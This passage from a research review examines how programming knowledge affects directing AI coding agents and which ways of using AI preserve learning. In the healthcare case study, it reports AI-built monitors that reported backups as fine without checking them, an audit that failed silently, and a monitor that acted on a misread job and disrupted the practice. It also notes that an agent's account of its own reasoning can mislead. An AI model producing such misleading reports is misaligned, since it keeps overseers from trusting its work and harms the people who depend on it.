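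Results from ordinary office work are similar. Epoch AI, a research organization, tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. In the later *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

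Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the remaining gaps in AI abilities are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a supervisor to notice. According to Cognition, which sells a coding agent, models have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated limits and anticipating the long-term effects of a change. People can make up for some of this by giving better instructions, and programming knowledge may help them do so.

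### Building applications without seeing any code

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) studied 100 university students in Zurich who built small web applications only by prompting an AI agent. All had taken an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers hid all of its code, including by blurring the text that scrolled past while it worked.

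Students received working applications to explore instead of written requirements, which they could have pasted into the prompt. They had to rebuild one, add features to another and reproduce a toy application whose labels didn't reveal its purpose. One researcher graded each feature without knowing who had built it. The students also answered 12 programming questions, wrote an explanation of a technical concept for a general reader and took a short reasoning test. The programming questions used pseudocode, an informal notation that doesn't require knowing a particular programming language.

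Students with higher programming scores built better applications (*r* = 0.39), and so did better writers (*r* = 0.29). A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other:

0.39² ≈ 0.15

Programming scores therefore accounted for about 15% of the differences in how well the applications worked. Writing scores accounted for about 8%, and the two together for 21%. The rest came from other causes and noise in the tests. If scores follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of students, the one with the higher programming score would build the better applications about 63% of the time. With 100 students, the true correlation between programming scores and application quality could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.54.

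People who reason well tend to do well at most things, so the researchers adjusted for scores on the reasoning test. The correlation for programming fell to 0.28 and remained statistically significant. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19 and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.066). The reasoning test was short and not very reliable, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the influence of general ability. The programming test was also imperfect, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is. A rough correction for the errors in both tests gives a correlation of about 0.25 for programming.

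None of this shows that teaching people computer science would make them better at directing agents, because nobody assigned the students to learn more or less of it. Those who had learned the most may already have been more patient or more interested in software, and might have done well without the courses. It is just as unclear why students who used language models more often tended to build worse applications (*r* = −0.26). Frequent use may have weakened their ability to express themselves, or weaker writers may have turned to AI more often. Thorgeirsson and colleagues draw no causal conclusion and call for controlled studies, which could give some students a course in programming concepts before testing everyone's prompting.

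The researchers suggest that programming knowledge might help because computer science courses teach people to break a problem into parts and describe a program's behavior precisely, which are both useful in a prompt. One of their experts graded the prompts for clarity and organization without seeing the results, and these grades predicted success better than either programming or writing scores did (*r* = 0.48). Prompt quality could account for about half of the link between writing scores and success, but the researchers don't report the same analysis for programming knowledge.

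In the web game experiment, background knowledge did not clearly predict how well agent users' games worked, but most of those students copied written requirements into their prompts. Students in the Zurich study had to work out and describe what the program should do. Programming knowledge may matter less for getting a program built once someone has written a good specification.

The link could be stronger in ordinary work, where developers can also use their knowledge to read and edit the code. It could be weaker now, since Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and current models need less guidance. Someone can build a good-looking application without being able to tell whether it loses data, but the experiment measured only performance with AI assistance, and only on features that a student could see and click.

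### A healthcare platform built without software training

*A Case Study* describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice now runs on. The platform handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice in 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

She couldn't check the code, so she controlled what the agents were allowed to do with it. She described each feature and approved the plan. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed it without seeing the first one's conversation. She then tried the feature on a private copy of the platform and decided whether it went live. The agents never had access to the real data. She approved which lessons they carried over to later sessions. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies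 the same question and compared their answers.

This case supports the compiler argument because so much of the platform worked. She built something she could not have built alone, and she put her effort into checks instead of reading code. The researchers later compared her checks with four published lists of security requirements that she hadn't consulted, and the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This doesn't show that the platform was secure, since 15 items had no check and a check can be wrong.

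Several of them were wrong, mostly in parts of the system that she couldn't see. Monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 20 return nothing and 76 of the others pass, the report shows 95%, although only 76 of the 100 are known to have passed. In the most serious case, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

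The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. But people make some of these mistakes too, and an experienced engineer would know to ask whether anyone had ever restored a backup. The operator began to ask similar questions. She recreated failures to see whether the tests would catch them, and said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had learned an important part of software engineering without learning to write code, though she learned it partly from faults in a system that a healthcare practice depended on.

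The researchers studied one project, and its operator helped create the process they evaluated. They can't show that her methods reduced the number of faults, or that another beginner would do as well.

### Which knowledge may become obsolete

Syntax is the easiest knowledge for programmers to give up. Agents rarely get it wrong, and the students in Zurich built working applications without seeing any. Routine code, such as a standard form or a conversion between file formats, is probably next, because it needs few decisions and people can test the result. Learners may still need to write such code as practice for reading and debugging, even if employers no longer ask for it.

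There is more evidence for the value of knowing concepts. The test that predicted success in Zurich covered definitions and how short programs behave, and it required no knowledge of a particular language. Knowing concepts also helps people work out what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of the problem of two customers buying the last item at the same moment won't mention it in a prompt or try it when checking the result. A good agent might handle this case anyway, but an inexperienced user couldn't tell whether it had.

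Diagnosis is changing quickly. Agents already fix many bugs without help, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 finds underlying causes that its earlier models missed. People may soon trace far fewer faults through code by hand, but they will still have to suspect that something is wrong when every report looks fine, as the healthcare operator learned to do with her backups.

Design judgment looks like the hardest skill to hand over, since it depends on long-term consequences and unstated limits, which Cognition says models handle badly. It can also include deciding what an automated system may do without approval. The monitor that disrupted the healthcare practice misread a job, but it did harm because it could act on its mistake. Setting limits on a monitor requires understanding how systems fail, but not knowing syntax.

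Better agents could shift this division further. An agent that asked about shipped parcels and vouchers before writing any code would make vague requests much safer. One that proved its code met a written specification would be even more like a compiler, although someone would have to check that the specification was right. If teams started keeping only the specification and regenerating the code each time they revised it, that would be a practical sign of the change. Only a few specialists might then need to read code, as is now the case with assembly.

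Agents are not yet reliable enough to work without supervision. A programmer needs years to develop good judgment, and nobody knows what agents will be able to do by then. Students who skip programming concepts now are betting that agents will become reliable before they have to supervise one. The specialists who remain would also get little practice because agents would seldom fail, as Bainbridge's argument about automation suggests.

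## Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Programmers who want to use AI and still be able to check its work can change the tool, the tasks they practice on or their working routine. Most proposed changes make people do some of the thinking before the AI finishes the job. In school mathematics, an assistant that gave hints instead of answers prevented a loss of learning, but there is much less evidence that such measures improve programmers' unaided skills.

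### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, students practiced on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. A third had a chatbot that used the same model but had instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints and withhold the answer.

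| Help during practice | Practice score, relative to textbook group | Exam score, relative to textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that most students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer. Students with the other chatbot had to attempt the problems themselves, which is probably why they didn't fall behind.

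But the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. Teachers had given the correct solutions to the chatbot that offered hints, while the ordinary one answered correctly only 51% of the time. Some students may have done badly in the exam because they copied faulty methods. A current model would rarely get high school mathematics wrong, so that part of the harm would probably be smaller now.

The hints more than doubled practice scores but didn't raise exam scores above the textbook group's. Students with the ordinary chatbot wrongly thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with hints overestimated how well they had done.

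In programming, the 275-student trial at the Technical University of Munich made a similar comparison. Iris' *Study Results*, the development team's account of its AI tutor, gives average exercise scores of 72% with ChatGPT, 57% with the tutor's hints and 30% without AI. ChatGPT did no measurable harm to learning in this trial, so there was no loss for the hints to prevent, and they lowered exercise scores by about 14 points compared with ChatGPT. Students who used the tutor were more motivated than those without AI (*d* = 0.55), which could matter over a whole course. The team excluded 177 of the original 452 participants for data quality reasons, which may have made the groups less comparable.

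LeetCoach, a practice website for programmers, has an AI coach that asks what approach the programmer would take, discusses why it might fail, and won't write the solution even when pressed. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues had 19 students solve three problems on one topic, with about ten minutes for each and the coach available only on the second. The nine novices did better on the third problem than on the first. Their gains, described in the paper as "substantial", were not statistically significant.

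The study had no control group, so it can't show whether LeetCoach works. By the third problem, students had already practiced the topic for about 20 minutes, and that practice might have helped them just as much without a coach. No expert had checked that the problems were equally difficult. The ten advanced students passed more than 80% of the tests from the start, so they had little room to improve.

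Assistants that guide beginners through a problem are fairly easy to build, because developers can give an ordinary model different instructions. In *Learning, Not Just Coding*, Sapoglu and Mohamed (2026) compared their assistant, VibeLearner, with an unrestricted one that used the same model. When a simulated beginner asked for a fix to a loop that ran one step too far, the unrestricted assistant supplied the corrected code, while VibeLearner asked the beginner to trace the loop by hand. Sapoglu and Mohamed tested only what the assistants wrote, with no real students, so they make no claim about learning.

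### Working through generated code

Many learners will want complete code whatever their teachers recommend. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested seven ways to make learners think about code before they could use it. In one, learners put scrambled lines in order. In another, "trace-and-predict", they worked out the values of variables as the code ran. In "lead-and-reveal", the AI asked what the next step should do and showed that line of code only after the learner answered.

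In the first study, 82 students practiced either with one of the seven techniques or with ordinary AI-generated code and an explanation. They then wrote two similar programs without AI. The lead-and-reveal group averaged 58 points, compared with 32 for the group given ordinary AI-generated code. But each group had only ten or eleven students, so even this large difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.058; the threshold was 0.007 because the study tested seven techniques).

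The researchers improved the two most promising techniques and tested them on 42 new students, each of whom also used ordinary generated code.

| How students got the code | Average time | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated code with explanation | 8 min | 58 |
| Lead-and-reveal | 14 min | 55 |
| Trace-and-predict | 21 min | 64 |

The differences in scores could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15), and lead-and-reveal had lost its advantage. The second test may have missed a real benefit, because it was less demanding, with students only filling in a few missing lines, and because they had spent only one main task on each technique. Still, these results give a busy programmer little reason to spend nearly twice as long on every piece of code.

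Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend lead-and-reveal mainly because it seemed to help students judge their own ability. The correlation between students' confidence and their later scores was 0.26 after lead-and-reveal and 0.16 after ordinary generated code. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but the difference between the two is small enough that it could be chance.

### Lessons alongside a coding agent

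Working developers are unlikely to answer a quiz before every change. *Agents That Teach*, by a team at the consulting company Accenture, proposes SHIELD, a system that holds its questions until the developer has time. The coding agent records what it changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. SHIELD searches this record for a concept that the developer doesn't seem to know, then puts a question about it in a side panel. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD generates a short lesson and later checks whether the developer understood it.

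In the team's example, an agent changes how a payment system resends failed messages, making it wait longer after each failure and vary the delay at random. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the main idea behind the change. A developer who can explain it is better prepared to review similar changes.

The team has built a prototype of SHIELD that works with Anthropic's coding agent but has not yet run its planned studies with users. Developers may ignore the panel because it never interrupts them. The lessons also depend on the agent's account of its own reasoning, which can be misleading.

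### Study modes in commercial assistants

Companies also offer teaching versions of their assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes a setting in ChatGPT that guides students step by step instead of giving quick answers. OpenAI planned to train this behavior into its main models once it knew what worked.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports "promising gains" from tools such as study mode. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* describes the results as mixed, because students gained in microeconomics but not in neuroscience. It also questions OpenAI's plan to measure learning in a new way, since the company is evaluating its own product. As OpenAI argues, a final exam doesn't show how a learner develops over time, but a new measure would be more convincing if it came from someone else. Neither subject was programming,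 so the study offers little evidence about whether study mode would help someone learn to debug.

### When ordinary AI access helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which students learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one. The 211 students, from Middlebury College, had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a short test without it, and a longer, unannounced one about a week later.

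Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). They were also more likely to have broken the rules on the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted this cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result does not have this problem.

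According to the paper's summary, gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. A week later, the first group scored 0.24 standard deviations above students without AI, and the second scored 0.24 below. But the second group was only 9% of AI users, or about six people, and neither difference was statistically significant. Students who used AI in both ways scored 0.28 above, but that estimate was also uncertain. As in the Trio experiment, students chose how to use AI.

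Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish trial. In four, steering people towards using AI as a tutor or taking their own notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. A fifth, the Munich trial, found no difference. In the sixth, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores, so advice alone may not be enough.

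Essay writing may differ from programming in what people learn by doing it. The students were tested on their subject, which they could learn by reading. Those without AI spent more than half of their time on writing activities, while AI users shifted about five percentage points of their time away from writing, mostly to reading and searching. Participants in the Trio experiment, by contrast, got their practice by writing the code.

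The students also had less reason to hurry than Shen and Tamkin's participants. They had little else to do in the laboratory, nearly all used most of the 35 minutes, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. A useful experiment would give programmers a fixed time with a new library and pay them for their scores on a quiz. If those using AI scored as well as those without it, speed and incentives would explain much of the loss in the Trio experiment.

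### Explaining code, repairing it and trying first

Sankaranarayanan's experiment is the best evidence from programming that requiring explanations helps. Novices who had to explain the AI's code before using it were much more likely to repair their app afterwards. Sankaranarayanan argues that explaining the code made them commit its logic to memory instead of passively accepting it.

But these novices also got feedback on their explanations and spent 17 minutes longer building their apps, and either could have produced some of the benefit. A better comparison group would have had the same extra time to study the code in any way they liked.

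Explaining code may mostly help people understand that particular code. In the first study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, one group answered questions about generated code and then wrote new programs. This technique was not among the three with the highest scores. Explaining could therefore reduce comprehension debt without much improving general programming skill. Developers could also explain a change aloud to a colleague, which needs no special software, but none of these experiments tested that.

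Practice on faulty code should help people learn to debug, since they have to find the cause and test a repair. The Auckland students repaired most of the bugs planted in their code, but took no later test. Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave a later test to 11 students who had practiced this way and found no sign of a benefit. Six of the 11 said the planted errors had confused them, and the group was more frustrated than students who received ordinary generated code. The editor had no debugging tools, which probably made the task harder. Teachers would probably do better to start with small faults and a failing test, as the Auckland course did.

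Some teachers and developers recommend attempting a problem before asking AI about it. The generation effect is some reason to expect this to work, and a failed attempt also shows the learner what to ask. Contractor and Reyes mention a mathematics platform that let students use AI tutoring only after they had attempted each problem. No experiment appears to have tested that rule with programmers. The closest approach tested is lead-and-reveal, which requires learners to propose each step before they see it, and its results were inconsistent.

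The order of exercises can matter too. In a study of Taiwanese high school students learning Python with the same AI tutor, those who got practice problems in an order adapted to them did better than those who worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, according to The Hechinger Report. Beginners gained the most. All the students were volunteers. Because they all had AI, the study doesn't show whether AI tutoring is better than learning without it.

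### Practice and tests without AI

Regular work without AI is the most direct way to slow skill loss, and some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do tasks by hand for this reason. But nobody seems to have tested how much practice a developer needs, or whether an hour a week would help.

The airline pilots in Casner's experiment had more trouble with thinking tasks than with steering, so a developer with a spare hour to practice without AI would probably do better to trace a difficult bug than to write a routine function. Real bugs would keep the practice relevant, and the developer could turn to the agent if an attempt took too long.

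Beginners need a different arrangement because they have no skill to maintain yet. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a proposal in *Nature Medicine* for doctors in training to first build competence without AI, then learn when to doubt it, and only then use it under supervision. Programming courses could follow the same order. However, the proposal acknowledges that it has no direct evidence from medical training. It would also be hard to stop students from using AI at home during the first stage.

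Tests without AI would show a school or employer what people can do unaided. They also provide some retrieval practice and give people a reason to learn. The research firm Gartner predicted that half of organizations worldwide would require "AI-free" skills assessments through 2026, according to The Next Web.

However, a test may not change how people study. The exams in the Turkish trial counted towards students' grades and came straight after practice, yet most students with the ordinary chatbot still asked it for answers. Practice scores also counted, which rewarded students for asking. A teacher who wants students to prepare for an unaided exam should probably not grade the AI-assisted homework.

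### Why people skip these measures

The drawbacks of these measures are immediate and easy to notice. Sankaranarayanan's required explanations made building an app take about 35% longer. Fifteen of the 42 students in the second study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues were reluctant to use trace-and-predict because it took so long. In the Munich trial, students rated ChatGPT as easier to use than the tutor and better at resolving problems with the exercise. ChatGPT was in fact better for the exercise, and students learned about as much with either, so their preference was reasonable.

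Deadlines make the extra effort harder to justify. In interviews for an earlier, 33-participant study of the Munich tutor, students said they put efficiency ahead of learning when they were short of time. At work, a manager can see that a developer finished late but usually can't see what she learned. The benefit may come months later, perhaps at another company, so an employer who pays for the extra time may not gain from it.

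People may also not know that they need the help. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that using AI would have raised their scores on the later test by about 25 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain. But better information won't persuade everyone, as the agent users in the web game experiment showed.

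Employers and teachers could make these measures easier to keep up by using them selectively. A team might require explanations only for changes to payments or security, where a missed fault would be expensive, and set aside paid time for debugging without AI. Developers would be more likely to accept this than a quiz on every change, although nobody has tested whether it is enough to preserve their skills.

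| Intervention | Evidence | Cost | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of answers | Large trial in school mathematics avoided a loss; Munich programming trial found no difference in learning | Lower scores on the exercise than with ChatGPT in Munich | Whether hints help programmers over a full course |
| Coaching that withholds solutions (LeetCoach) | 19 students, no control group, gains not significant | Slower help | Whether practice alone explains the gains |
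| Lead-and-reveal, trace-and-predict | Two experiments, no significant gain in unaided scores | About 1.8 to 2.7 times as long in the second study | Whether longer use would show a benefit |
| Short lessons alongside an agent (SHIELD) | None yet; prototype only | A few minutes per lesson | Whether developers would use it |
| Commercial study modes | Gains in one of two subjects, neither of them programming | Slower answers | Whether results carry over to programming |
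| Ordinary AI used as a tutor | Higher scores with AI access in an essay experiment; comparison by type of use not randomized | Time spent asking and reading | Whether it works when the task itself is the practice |
| Required explanations | 16 of 26 repaired their app, against 6 of 26 without the requirement | About 35% longer to build | Whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar code |
| Practice on faulty code | Students repaired most planted bugs; no benefit in a small later test | Frustration, preparation time | Whether debugging skill improves |
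| Trying first, asking later | Indirect support from memory research; rule untested with programmers | Slower start, failed attempts | How long to try before asking |
| Regular practice without AI | Untested with programmers | Lost working time | How much practice is enough |
| Assessments without AI | Show unaided ability; did not prevent the loss in the Turkish trial | Supervision and test design | Whether they change how people learn |
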